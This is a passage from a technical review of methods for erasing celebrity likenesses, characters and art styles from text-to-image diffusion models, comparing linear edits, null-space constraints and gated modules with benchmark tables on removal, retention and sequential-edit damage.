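In the example with $\lambda=0.1$, the fraction is 0.17, although the original similarity was 0.8. The preservation term thus prevents most of the disturbance when there is one target and one name to protect.

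Each additional target shifts the same retained name slightly. These shifts can cancel if they point in different directions, but a shared anchor makes that less likely. Li and colleagues map all 100 celebrities in their largest test to "person", so every edit pushes outputs away from some celebrity and towards the same place. Suppose that 1,000 targets each moved a retained name by 0.01. The total shift would be about 0.3 if the directions were unrelated and 10 if they were identical. Real edits presumably fall between these totals.

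The compromise also gets harder as the lists get longer. Once the targets and retained names together outnumber the dimensions of the space, some of their vectors must be linear combinations of others. In general, no $D$ can then satisfy all the conditions, and least squares spreads the error across all the names.

### The null space and its 768 dimensions

SPEED makes preservation a hard requirement. It allows only edits with $DC_0=0$, which respond solely to directions that no retained vector contains. These directions form the null space of the retained set, and SPEED finds them by decomposing a matrix of the retained vectors:

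$$C_0C_0^{\top}=U\Lambda U^{\top},\qquad P=\hat U\hat U^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and the entries of the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ measure how much the retained vectors extend along each one. $\hat U$ keeps only the columns whose entry is zero. Multiplying a vector by $P$ removes everything that it shares with the retained names, so the method edits the weights with $DP$ instead of $D$:

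$$\min_D\;\|(W+DP)C_1-WC_*\|^2+\|DP\|^2$$

The preservation error drops out of the objective because $DPC_0$ is zero for any $D$. The second term only keeps the edit small. In the two-dimensional example, $P$ keeps only the component along $(0.6,-0.8)$.

The price is that every independent retained name uses up a dimension:

$$\dim(\text{null space})=d_0-\text{rank}(C_0)$$

Text vectors in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have $d_0 = 768$ dimensions. Protecting 100 independent names leaves 668 dimensions for edits, and protecting 500 leaves 268. Protecting 768 leaves none, so any edit disturbs at least one protected name. Editing more cross-attention layers does not help, because they all receive the same text vectors.

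Lists of this length are realistic. For their tests on cartoon characters, Li and colleagues chose 1,352 characters to retain from Wikipedia pages with at least 500,000 views over four years. SPEED handles such lists by relaxing the guarantee in two ways. It protects only the names that an unprotected edit would disturb more than average. It also treats very small entries of $\Lambda$ as zero, which gives the edit more freedom but lets it disturb the retained names slightly.

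SPEED's filter may drop a name that looks safe before the constraint applies but is not safe afterwards. In the small example, an unprotected edit would not move a name at $(0,1)$, so the filter would drop that name from the list. The edit that protects $(0.8,0.6)$ would then move it by 1.89. The effect is probably much milder with hundreds of spare dimensions.

Long lists of targets cause a separate problem, even if the developer protects no other names. Suppose an edit maps 768 linearly independent targets exactly to "person". Every text vector is a weighted sum of those 768, and a linear layer maps a weighted sum of inputs to the same weighted sum of their outputs. The edited layer would therefore produce some multiple of "person" for every prompt, including one for a bridge at sunset.

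A developer with thousands of names therefore cannot rely on an exact linear edit, but an approximate one may still be useful. A small shift in a retained name's vector may not make the face unrecognisable, and names of people probably occupy fewer directions than their number suggests. However, this clustering leaves little to distinguish each target from the retained names, so by Zhang and colleagues' rule the exact edit has to be large. Gandikota and colleagues reported that removing more than 500 artists degraded image generation in general, even with preservation terms.

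Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, blame the disturbance on adding $D$, which changes the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. In a small test with prompts for a cat, scrambling those angles badly damaged the pictures. Their method instead multiplies $W$ by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the whole layer and keeps all lengths and angles. The edit is still linear, and it cannot merge two different outputs into one. In the two-dimensional example, the best orthogonal matrix leaves both the target and the retained name within about 0.14 of where they should be, but it sends the anchor almost exactly to the target's old position. A prompt for "person" would then produce the actor. Sun and colleagues guard against such swaps with a preservation term computed from a large set of ordinary captions. They also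 acknowledge that the requirements conflict when many targets must each match an anchor exactly, so for longer lists they steer the targets as a group.

### Modules that switch on and off

The dimension limit applies to linear edits of a single layer but not to gated or other nonlinear modules, which do not have to respond in proportion to overlap. In the example, a module that acted only when a vector's similarity to the target exceeded 0.9 would redirect the target and leave the other two people unchanged. No matrix $D$ can do that, because the three vectors lie in one plane, so its effect on two of them determines its effect on the third.

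Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, build such a module from two small layers with a nonlinear step between them. It works on the features of the half-finished picture. At each chosen layer, the program measures what share $E$ of the features lies in directions associated with the target, then multiplies the module's output by

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{1+e^{-40(E-\tau)}}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The gate is steep: at 0.1 below the threshold it lets through about 2% of the correction, and at 0.1 above it about 98%. The similar method GLoCE, as *TEA* (2026) describes it, adds one gated module per target and calibrates each gate to stay closed for similar concepts.

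A thousand targets would then require a thousand GLoCE modules, and each gate could still open for the wrong person. Li and colleagues also consider external modules fragile in published models because users can remove them, whereas a linear edit leaves no separate part to remove.

### Every celebrity is also a person

Removing names can damage not only other names but also the general concept to which all the targets belong. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, arrange concepts as parents and children. A macaw and a bald eagle are children of "bird", and every celebrity is a child of "person". When a model learns to suppress one actor, it suppresses some features specific to her and others that any picture of a person needs. Each further removal suppresses the shared features again, so repeated removal gradually damages "person"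 itself. Tu and colleagues show this happening in Stable Diffusion as the number of erased celebrities rises. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty of removing celebrities to the strong face prior that all identities share.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, analyse a closely related process for sequential removals. Each single-target edit has the simple form $D_i=\alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}$, in which $\beta_i$ determines how strongly a vector $c$ triggers the edit and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the output then moves. After $n$ edits, the squared displacement of an unrelated prompt is

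$$\Big\|\sum_i D_ic\Big\|^2=\sum_i(\beta_i^{\top}c)^2\|\alpha_i\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}(\beta_i^{\top}c)(\alpha_i^{\top}\alpha_j)(\beta_j^{\top}c)$$

The first sum has $n$ terms and the second has $n(n-1)$, so 1,000 removals produce 999,000 interactions between pairs of edits. Some of these interactions cancel, but if each edit responds to the anchor "person", any prompt that partly involves that concept triggers all of the edits, and the interactions tend to add up. In celebrity removal, the parent and the anchor are usually the same word, so the edits degrade the concept that is supposed to replace the celebrities.

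Wu and colleagues' method, CEASE, therefore adds the anchor to the vectors that no edit may change. When it detects interference, it also removes from each new edit the main output directions that earlier edits have used. Protecting the anchor uses up one dimension, however many people the developer removes. Avoiding the earlier directions becomes harder as edits accumulate, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions.

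Tu and colleagues protect the parent during training. They first group the targets by similarity and ask a language model to name each group's parent. Each group then shares one small trainable addition to the weights, where earlier methods trained one per target. The addition is a product of two thin matrices, a standard technique known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA):

$$o=Wh+ABh$$

Here $h$ is the incoming text vector and $o$ is the output. $B$ reduces $h$ to a few numbers, five in the main experiments, and $A$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. Ordinary LoRA trains both matrices, but SuPLoRA, the paper's method, fixes $B$ in advance and trains only $A$.

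To choose $B$, the developer collects text vectors for descriptions of the parent, finds their main directions, and fills the rows of $B$ with directions perpendicular to those. If a vector $h_p$ lies within the parent's main directions, $Bh_p=0$, so $ABh_p=0$ for any $A$. Training can then change the outputs for individual celebrities without changing the output for "person". Tu and colleagues derive the same result from the training steps. If $G$ is the step that ordinary training would apply to $W$, a step on $A$ alone changes the combined weights by $GB^{\top}B$, which is $G$ with every component outside the rows of $B$ removed.

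The guarantee covers the parent, "person", but not its other children. A retained actor's vector has parts outside the directions of "person", and the edit can still act on those. A target whose vector lies almost entirely within the parent's directions is hard to remove, because $B$ discards most of what identifies it. The paper's appendix tests narrower parents that combine gender, occupation and skin colour. These should protect more of what similar people share, but they leave less of the target's vector for the edit to act on.

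The parent's protection also weakens when the developer merges the groups into a single set of weights. SuPLoRA computes a matrix that acts as much as possible like each group's addition on that group's targets and like the original model on general concepts. Much like UCE, it minimises a sum of squared errors, so a long enough list of targets can again force a trade-off between removing the targets and preserving the names and concepts that the developer wanted to keep.

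## Experiments: removing up to two thousand names at once from image models

Researchers test how many names a developer can remove by editing a model and checking the pictures it then produces. Most have removed no more than 100 celebrities. One group removed more than 2,000 names, though about a third of these stood for artists' styles.

### The hundred-celebrity test

Lu, Wang and colleagues introduced the usual test in *MACE* (2024). They chose 200 celebrities whom the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source face-recognition program, recognised in more than 99% of portraits by Stable Diffusion v1.4. They listed 100 for removal and used the other 100 to measure how much the edit damaged the model's ability to draw people it was meant to keep. The edited model generates pictures from short prompts, such as "a portrait of" followed by a name from either list, and the detector predicts who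 is in each picture.

For $Acc_e$ and $Acc_r$, only the detector's first guess counts. A harmonic mean combines the two scores:

$$H_o=\frac{2}{(1-Acc_e)^{-1}+(Acc_r)^{-1}}$$

When Li and colleagues removed 100 celebrities with UCE, $Acc_e$ was 0 and $Acc_r$ was 20.92%, so

$$H_o=\frac{2}{1+1/0.2092}=\frac{2}{5.780}\approx 34.6\%$$

The ordinary average of 100% and 20.92% is about 60%, but a harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two. Even so, a score below 50% is weak evidence of selective removal. If an edit damaged every face equally, the detector would recognise the same share $p$ of removed and retained celebrities, and $H_o$ would be $2p(1-p)$, which can be as high as 50%.

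The detector also cannot distinguish a successful replacement from a ruined picture. When Lu and colleagues removed celebrities with ESD, an older method that fine-tunes the network, fewer of the pictures contained any face. Researchers therefore also generate pictures from ordinary captions. They usually report the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions (higher is better), and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much one set of pictures differs from another (lower is better).

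### How MACE removes a hundred people

MACE first deals with the words around the name, because the text encoder mixes information between words. In "Bill Clinton in an official photo", the words after his name also carry traces of him. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one for the marker that ends the prompt, these traces were enough for the model to still draw a puppy. MACE therefore uses a closed-form edit to make the surrounding words produce the same outputs as they would next to a generic phrase.

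MACE then trains a separate small LoRA addition to the weights for each celebrity. The program generates eight pictures of the person, and a segmentation tool marks where they appear in each one. Over 50 training steps, the addition learns to reduce the attention that those areas give to the name. The training focuses on later denoising steps. In the early steps, the picture is a vague outline that could still become anyone, so changing them could also damage pictures of other people, such as Bill Murray.

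Finally, MACE merges the 100 additions into one set of weights. It solves a least-squares problem so that the merged weights have the same effect on each target as that target's own addition, while ordinary captions keep their original outputs. When training did not focus on later steps, averaging the additions left only 32.2% of pictures of retained celebrities recognisable. Merging by least squares instead raised this to 61.8%, and also training mainly on later steps raised it to 84.6%.

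Li and colleagues later ran the test with 10, 50 and 100 celebrities removed. Each time, they generated 500 pictures of removed celebrities and 500 of retained ones. ConAbl, in the table below, is another method that fine-tunes the network.

| Method | $Acc_r$ after 10 removals | $Acc_r$ after 50 | $Acc_r$ after 100 | $Acc_e$ after 100 | $H_o$ after 100 | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
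| Unedited model | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 17.7% | – |
| ConAbl | 77.9% | 75.4% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 58.0% | 2.5 hours |
| UCE | 71.2% | 31.9% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 2 seconds |
| RECE | 67.4% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.2% | 11 seconds |
| MACE | 87.7% | 84.3% | 80.2% | 4.8% | 87.1% | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 89.1% | 88.5% | 85.5% | 5.9% | 89.6% | 5 seconds |

UCE's perfect removal score, an $Acc_e$ of zero, is misleading because a model that produced only noise would get the same score. After 100 removals with UCE, the model's CLIP score on ordinary captions had fallen from 26.5 to 13.5, so it was failing at unrelated requests too. With SPEED, the CLIP score fell only to 26.2.

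SPEED preserved more retained celebrities than MACE and was about 350 times faster, but it left slightly more of the targets recognisable. Sun and colleagues note that SPEED's five-second runtime excludes the time needed to prepare its lists of names to retain. Either method would be fast enough for a company that updates its model once a week, so the speed difference matters less than the number of failures.

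### The same method can pass one test and fail another

The scores depend heavily on who runs the test. Sun and colleagues repeated it, and so did Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, before moving on to a much longer list. All three groups followed Lu and colleagues' setup and used Stable Diffusion v1.4, but their results for $Acc_r$ after 50 removals differ widely:

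| Method | Li and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.7% | 97.5% | 90.9% |
| UCE | 31.9% | 88.3% | 1.4% |
| MACE | 84.3% | 93.2% | 84.6% |
| SPEED | 88.5% | 95.1% | 73.8% |

In Sun and colleagues' test, UCE preserved most of the retained celebrities, but 38.9% of the pictures of its targets were still recognisable. In the other two tests, it removed practically all the targets but also most of the retained celebrities. The results probably differ because the user of UCE has to choose how much weight to give preservation relative to erasure. Little of the difference can come from Seo and colleagues' rule that a retained celebrity counted as recognised only if the detector was at least 90% confident, because the unedited model still scored 90.9% under that rule.

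SPEED beat MACE in two of the tests and lost clearly in the third, so a ranking from a single paper is weak evidence, especially when the authors' own method comes first. The more reliable finding is that well-tuned methods can remove 50 to 100 famous people from this model and keep most others recognisable.

Orthogonal Concept Erasure, Sun and colleagues' method of rotating whole layers, came first in their own test. After 100 removals, which took 4.3 seconds, $Acc_e$ was 3.4% and $Acc_r$ was 94.4%, compared with 5.2% and 92.7% for SPEED. Each score is based on about 500 pictures, so differences this small could be due to chance. Treating the targets as a group seems to have helped, since $Acc_e$ was 7.6% and $Acc_r$ was 91.4% when the method matched each target to its anchor separately. The disadvantage is that the pictures may show something between concepts instead of the chosen replacement.

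*Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another closed-form method, ScaPre. It dampens the edit in directions where many targets overlap and concentrates the changes on the parts of each layer that best indicate whether a prompt contains a target. Removing 50 concepts took two minutes. The authors report that ScaPre can remove up to five times as many concepts as the best earlier method at acceptable picture quality. However, their main tests used 50 kinds of object from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and 50 artists' styles.

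Results for objects may not carry over to people. MACE removes celebrities well, but in Deng and colleagues' test a classifier still recognised 78.9% of the objects MACE was supposed to have removed, compared with 3.9% for ScaPre. Their most relevant experiment for likeness requests used five groups of lookalikes, such as breeds of retriever, and tried to remove two from each group while keeping three. With ScaPre, the classifier recognised 5.8% of the pictures of removed concepts and 76.3% of the pictures of kept ones. With UCE, it recognised only 5.6% of the kept ones. A similar test on actors who resemble one another would be more informative than the usual test, which uses celebrities chosen because a detector can easily identify them.

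### One module per person, or one change for everyone

GLoCE uses one gated module per person and needs no training. According to *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025), it generates a few pictures and uses them to set each module's matrices and gate. During later image generation, the module removes the target's main components from the image features and replaces them with features of a distant but related concept. It acts only where the target appears, so the background should stay much the same.

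*TEA* describes the opposite approach, a single change to the text encoder that covers everyone on the list. For each celebrity, a language model writes ten prompts and five harmless alternatives to each prompt. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by their text vectors, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The rest of the image model stays the same, and images take no longer to generate.

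When the researchers removed up to ten celebrities with TEA, fewer than 1% of the pictures of targets remained recognisable, but $Acc_r$ fell from 89.7% with one removal to 82.6% with ten. GLoCE kept $Acc_r$ close to the unedited model's 89.8%, although 5.2% of the pictures of targets were still recognisable after five or ten removals. GLoCE's overall score was slightly higher than TEA's after both five and ten removals.

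Neither result shows what would happen with a thousand people. TEA lost seven points over nine extra removals, which suggests it would do worse on longer lists. GLoCE's modules slowed generation by about 20% in a separate test on explicit content, and a longer list needs more of them. GLoCE was also easier to attack. When the researchers used the model's weights to search for prompts that brought back a removed celebrity, they succeeded in 38% of cases against GLoCE and 4% against TEA.

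GLoCE may also harm lookalikes more than the celebrity test suggests. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that GLoCE damages concepts close to the target, and proposes a method that explicitly protects them. The 100 retained celebrities in the usual test include few people who closely resemble any one target, so the average can hide this damage.

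### Two thousand names at once

Seo and colleagues removed 2,072 concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in one run. Their method, ETC, uses one nonlinear module for the whole list, so the 768-dimension limit does not apply.

**Modelling a name.** A name's vector changes with the sentence around it, so ETC represents each name as a cloud of vectors. The program inserts the name into 2,582 sentences written by ChatGPT, such as one about somebody lighting a fire in the snow. It records the vector of the name's last token each time and compresses it to 32 dimensions. It then fits a mixture of Student's t-distributions, which resemble bell curves but allow for more outliers:

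$$P_c(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\pi_i\;t(z\mid\mu_i,\Sigma_i,\nu_i)$$

Here $z$ is a compressed vector for the name $c$. Each of the four components has a weight $\pi_i$, a centre $\mu_i$, a spread $\Sigma_i$ and a parameter $\nu_i$ that controls how common outliers are.

The program targets vectors that are likely under a name's distribution and preserves those that are unlikely, so the developer doesn't need a list of names to keep. The results depend on choosing the right distribution. When Seo and colleagues removed 50 celebrities using ordinary bell curves instead, 9.0% of the pictures of targets remained recognisable, compared with 0.2% using their chosen distribution.

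Most methods replace an actor with a generic "person". ETC instead mixes the vector distributions of three other concepts, then finds the linear transformation plus shift that moves the target's distribution as close as possible to the mixture. For Chris Evans, the three concepts were Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. A more flexible map would send some vectors to each of the three actors and produce their faces. This simpler map sends the vectors to the space between the actors, where the model tends to generate a face that belongs to no real person.

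This could create a new likeness problem if the invented face resembles one of the three real faces it came from. Seo and colleagues show example pictures in which it does not, but their main evaluation tested only whether the target was still present. A company would also need to compare the replacement with those three people.

**Training the eraser.** The module, called MoEraser, is a mixture of experts, meaning a set of small networks and a router that selects some of them for each input. In the largest run the router used 12 of 16 experts. If $M(f)$ is the correction that the module adds to a text vector $f$, and $W$ is the layer that passes the vector to the image model, training minimises

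$$\|W(f_{\text{tar}}+M(f_{\text{tar}}))-Wf_{\text{map}}\|^2+\lambda\,\|W(f_{\text{keep}}+M(f_{\text{keep}}))-Wf_{\text{keep}}\|^2$$

The first term moves the target $f_{\text{tar}}$ to its replacement $f_{\text{map}}$. The second penalises any change to a vector $f_{\text{keep}}$ from outside the target's territory, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Nonlinearity made a large difference. With 50 celebrities, a linear module of the same size left 7.9% of the pictures of targets recognisable, while MoEraser left 0.2%. A single nonlinear network with gates left 0.5%, so the mixture of experts added little at that scale.

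Preparing the data and training the module for 2,072 concepts took about eight hours on one graphics card. The module added 75 million parameters, or about 8% of the model's size.

### What people recognised afterwards

The run removed 2,072 concepts, made up of 949 celebrities, 430 fictional characters and 693 artistic styles. People and characters accounted for 1,379 of them, and none were brands. Seo and colleagues measured the damage using 325 other celebrities, 279 characters and 430 styles.

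No detector covers all three groups reliably, so the researchers asked 203 people to judge 40 pictures each. Participants saw a picture from the original model next to one from an edited model, and said whether the concept was still there and whether the quality had been preserved. The table shows how often they said the concept was still there. CPE is an earlier nonlinear method that adds modules for each target.

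| Method | Celebrities: removed / retained | Characters: removed / retained | Styles: removed / retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 20.0% / 27.8% | 20.7% / 14.0% | 25.4% / 24.0% |
| SPEED | 21.6% / 21.7% | 9.8% / 12.7% | 14.3% / 19.4% |
| MACE | 39.6% / 46.8% | 16.2% / 16.2% | 31.0% / 31.7% |
| CPE | 16.4% / 54.4% | 11.5% / 43.0% | 22.4% / 60.0% |
| ETC | 9.9% / 68.8% | 13.0% / 71.9% | 13.0% / 71.9% |

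At this scale, the three methods that edit the model's existing weights barely distinguished targets from everyone else. With SPEED, participants recognised removed and retained celebrities equally often. This fits the theory, since the 2,072 targets far outnumber the 768 dimensions of the text vectors. But the comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage, since their developers had mostly tested them on 100 names or fewer.

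ETC was the only method that both removed most targets and preserved most other concepts in all three groups. Its scores for characters and styles are identical to three decimal places, which could be a copying error. If the judgments were spread evenly, each score is based on about 225 of them, with a margin of error of around six points. That margin is too small to explain ETC's lead over CPE in preserving celebrities.

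A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, judged the same images and also ranked ETC first overall in each group. It recognised 15% of removed celebrities and 96% of retained ones, far above the 68.8% of retained celebrities that human participants recognised. The human figure may be the better guide to what users would notice. SAFREE barely changed anything and left 87.9% of removed celebrities recognisable, and participants recognised 90.1% of the retained ones. ETC therefore probably reduced human recognition of retained celebrities by around 20 percentage points.

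ETC did much less harm to ordinary pictures than to pictures of other celebrities. Its CLIP score on general captions was 31.28, compared with 31.34 for the unedited model, while MACE's fell to 18.24. A developer who tested ETC only on general captions would miss most of the harm to other celebrities.

### Can someone just take the module out?

To stop users from deleting the module, Seo and colleagues deliberately damage the layer $W$ and train the module to compensate:

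$$W_{\text{cor}}=W+\alpha\,e\,p^{\top}$$

The matrix $p$ contains the main directions of the target vectors, $e$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the damage. The model works almost normally with the module in place, but without it the damaged layer ruins the pictures.

The researchers tested this defence on 50 removed celebrities, not on the full list. Deleting the module cut the share of recognisable pictures of retained celebrities from 89.4% to 7.2%. Only 0.1% of pictures of the removed celebrities were recognisable after the deletion, so an attacker would gain nothing from deletion alone.

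However, the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 is public, so anyone could copy the undamaged layer from it. The defence makes more sense for a new model whose unedited weights the developer never releases. Even then, an attacker might train a replacement layer or restore one face through personalisation.

### Whose names, and which models

Claims about scale are easy to misread because researchers count different things. Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE by removing the painting styles of up to 1,000 artists, not their faces. EMCID, another editing method from 2024, handled 1,000 edits at once, but these were not 1,000 people or characters, and an edit can also correct or update a concept instead of removing it. For people and characters, the largest of these tests remains Seo and colleagues' run, with 1,379.

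Most of the evidence also comes from old models. Stable Diffusion v1.4 dates from 2022, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on models of that generation. Li and colleagues show example pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, and Sun and colleagues show others from FLUX, but their tests with 100 celebrities used only the older model.

Seo and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 by removing 250 celebrities, 114 characters and 151 styles. ETC left 23.1% of the pictures of removed celebrities recognisable, more than twice the share on Stable Diffusion v1.4, even though it removed only about a quarter as many celebrities. It preserved 72.9% of the retained celebrities. SPEED did much worse. Participants recognised 42.5% of the removed celebrities and the same share of the retained ones, and judged that only 19.2% of the pictures had kept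 their quality. Results from Stable Diffusion v1.4 may therefore overstate how well these methods work on the models that companies use now.

Nearly all the prompts name the target in a short phrase about a portrait, sketch or photograph, so a low $Acc_e$ shows only that the name no longer works in such phrases.

The choice of celebrities limits the results further. Lu and colleagues selected people whom the model drew almost perfectly and the detector almost always recognised. A model may draw a less famous actor only roughly, so removing her could be easier but harder to verify. The detector recognises about 2,300 celebrities, and a private person who asks for removal is unlikely to be among them. To verify that person's removal, a developer would have to compare the output with reference photographs or ask people who know the face.

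## Experiments: side effects and removals that arrive one after another

The hundred-celebrity test includes few lookalikes and removes all the targets at once. A company faces harder conditions, because an actor who asks for removal may have lookalikes who did not ask, and the company will have to remove her from a model it has already edited for other people. Researchers have tested both situations, although more often with objects and painting styles than with people.

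### Damage to close neighbours

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, a collection of over 100 concepts for measuring how erasing a concept affects its neighbours. A neighbour may look like the target (cat and tiger), be an artist with a similar style, belong to the same group (goldfish and guppy) or often appear with the target (sun and moon). The researchers erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion v1.4, generated over 100 pictures of each related concept and classified them with CLIP. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the erased concepts and their neighbours. The AdvUnlearn and Receler methods also train against prompts designed to bring the target back.

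| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Erased artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

UCE did little harm to similar objects, but it left many of the targets recognisable. Receler removed almost all of its targets, but it also removed two thirds of the recognisable pictures in similar artists' styles. A single removal caused this damage, so long lists of removals are not the only problem. The results for artists concern painting styles, so they are only indirect evidence about actors who look alike.

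UCE also worsened some pictures of concepts it should have left alone. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of pictures of such concepts, each pair with one picture from the original model and one from the edited model. They tended to prefer the original model's picture for its quality and lack of distortions.

One remedy is to list the neighbouring concepts that the method should protect. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat", they added one by one to this list similar animals such as the tiger and the panther. Pictures of these animals improved, though not to their original quality, and cats gradually reappeared. A developer who protects an actor's lookalikes may therefore restore the model's ability to depict the actor. Choosing a closer anchor, such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh, did not reliably help the neighbours.

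With brands, an edit can also damage the rest of the picture. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) removed the Nike logo from shoes, the Coca-Cola logo from bottles and the wings from a Pegasus. A program that answers questions about pictures checked whether the target was gone and whether the other details in the prompt remained. ESD scored 94 out of 100 for removal but only 59 when the score also covered the other details. EraseFlow, the paper's own method, scored about 82 for removal and 76 when the other details were included. EraseFlow's result is more useful for a company that wants to keep drawing sports shoes without the logo.

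EraseFlow trains the model to treat a prompt for Nike shoes like one for "sports shoes" throughout the denoising process. Kusumba and colleagues prove that, if this training succeeds perfectly, both prompts produce the same distribution of pictures. The proof doesn't limit how much the training can affect other prompts, and in the comparison on FLUX described earlier, EraseFlow badly damaged the model's ability to depict politicians it was meant to retain.

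### Damage to "person" and to unrelated objects

Tu and colleagues measured how removing concepts in one category affects another. They used celebrities and everyday objects that Stable Diffusion v1.4 draws recognisably, and erased up to 20 of each in the experiment below. They then generated eight pictures each of 100 retained celebrities and 100 retained objects. SuPLoRA is their method for protecting the parent concept.

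| Erased | MACE: retained objects | MACE: retained celebrities | SuPLoRA: retained objects | SuPLoRA: retained celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.87% | 83.87% | 93.38% | 84.63% |
| 20 objects | 79.87% | 81.00% | 82.50% | 83.25% |
| 10 objects, 10 celebrities | 81.25% | 81.62% | 87.00% | 81.63% |
| 20 objects, 20 celebrities | 59.12% | 76.62% | 73.88% | 82.00% |

With MACE, erasing ten celebrities along with ten objects harmed the retained objects almost as much as erasing twenty objects. This is surprising because an actor has little in common with retained objects such as a pineapple or a washbasin. The effect in the other direction was smaller, as doubling the number of erased objects lowered the score for retained celebrities by only about three points. The compromise MACE makes when it merges its separate additions may spread errors to unrelated concepts. SuPLoRA merges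 fewer additions and harmed the retained objects less.

A developer who tests a likeness removal only on other faces could miss this kind of damage. With 20 of each category erased, the score for retained celebrities would still look acceptable, even though two in five pictures of retained objects had become unrecognisable.

The evidence about "person" itself is weaker. In the paper's example pictures, a prompt for a person no longer produced a coherent picture after MACE and two other methods had erased 30 celebrities. The measured decline is much smaller. With MACE, the average CLIP score for parent concepts fell from 26.58 after ten objects were erased to 25.91 after 20 objects and 20 celebrities. But this average also covers parents such as "bird" and "mammal", so it could hide serious damage to "person".

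A separate comparison tested how SuPLoRA's fixed matrix affects parent concepts. Ordinary LoRA scored 25.19. Fixing the matrix at random values raised the score to 26.08, and choosing directions perpendicular to the parent's, as SuPLoRA does, raised it to 26.21. Most of the gain on this measure therefore came from training fewer weights rather than from the directions the theory recommends.

### When each request edits the last model

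Legal requests arrive separately, and the simplest response is to apply each new edit to the latest version of the model. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this with ConAbl and Sculpting Memory, a newer method designed to remove several concepts. They used a version of Stable Diffusion that reliably draws 60 styles and 20 kinds of object, and removed 12 styles or 12 objects one after another. After each removal, they checked 12 styles and eight objects that they never removed.

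ConAbl and Sculpting Memory both handled the first removal request well. After a few more, ConAbl had lost much of its ability to draw the retained concepts, and after 12 it no longer produced meaningful pictures. Sculpting Memory performed better at first but had also collapsed by the twelfth removal. When the researchers removed celebrities, ConAbl collapsed after only six. ESD failed in the same way when they used it to remove celebrities from SDXL, a larger and later version of Stable Diffusion.

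Lee and colleagues trace the failure to drift, the distance $d$ between the edited weights and the original ones. When they removed all the concepts together, the drift stayed about the same however many there were. When they removed them in sequence, it grew with every request. They connect drift to damage with an approximate bound:

$$|L(\theta^{\star})-L(\theta^{\dagger})|\;\le\;\|\nabla L(\theta^{\dagger})\|\,d+\tfrac12\|H(\theta^{\dagger})\|\,d^{2},\qquad d=\|\theta^{\star}-\theta^{\dagger}\|$$

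Here $\theta^{\dagger}$ is the original weights, $\theta^{\star}$ is the edited weights, and $L$ is the model's error on retained concepts. $\nabla L$ is the slope of that error at the original weights and $H$ is its curvature. Both should be small in a well-trained model, so an edit that stays close to the original weights can do little harm. The bound does not show that a large drift must do harm, and it omits higher-order terms, so it is least reliable far from the original weights, where the collapse happens.

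To test whether sequential removal causes more drift only because it involves more training, the researchers stopped each run once it had removed 99% of its targets. By the sixth concept, both approaches had used 2,100 training steps, but the sequential model had drifted much further.

They then tried several ways of limiting the drift:

- a penalty on changes from the previous version of the model;
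- selective fine-tuning, which updates only the weights that matter most for the current target;
- merging, which removes each concept separately from the original model and combines the results;
- gradient projection, which takes out of each training step the part that would change closely related concepts.

All of them helped. Of the first three, merging gave the best overall retention, while gradient projection best preserved concepts of the same kind as the target, such as other styles. Combinations worked better still. For celebrities on the older model, gradient projection with selective fine-tuning gave the best results. On SDXL, merging beat gradient projection alone, so the best choice seems to depend on the model and the erasure method.

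Gradient projection works for the same reason as SPEED's null space. A language model suggests related concepts, and the method removes the part of each update that lies in the space spanned by their text vectors. This targets the right concepts, because after one style was removed, the retained styles with the most similar text vectors degraded most.

### A hundred requests in a row

Wu and colleagues ran a much longer test, removing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 one at a time. They then used a vision-language model to identify the person in each picture. Their method is CEASE. "Gradient projection" refers to Lee and colleagues' remedy combined with ConAbl.

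| Method | Removed celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.5 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 22.0 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.2 |
| Gradient projection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.2 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 25.3 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.1 |
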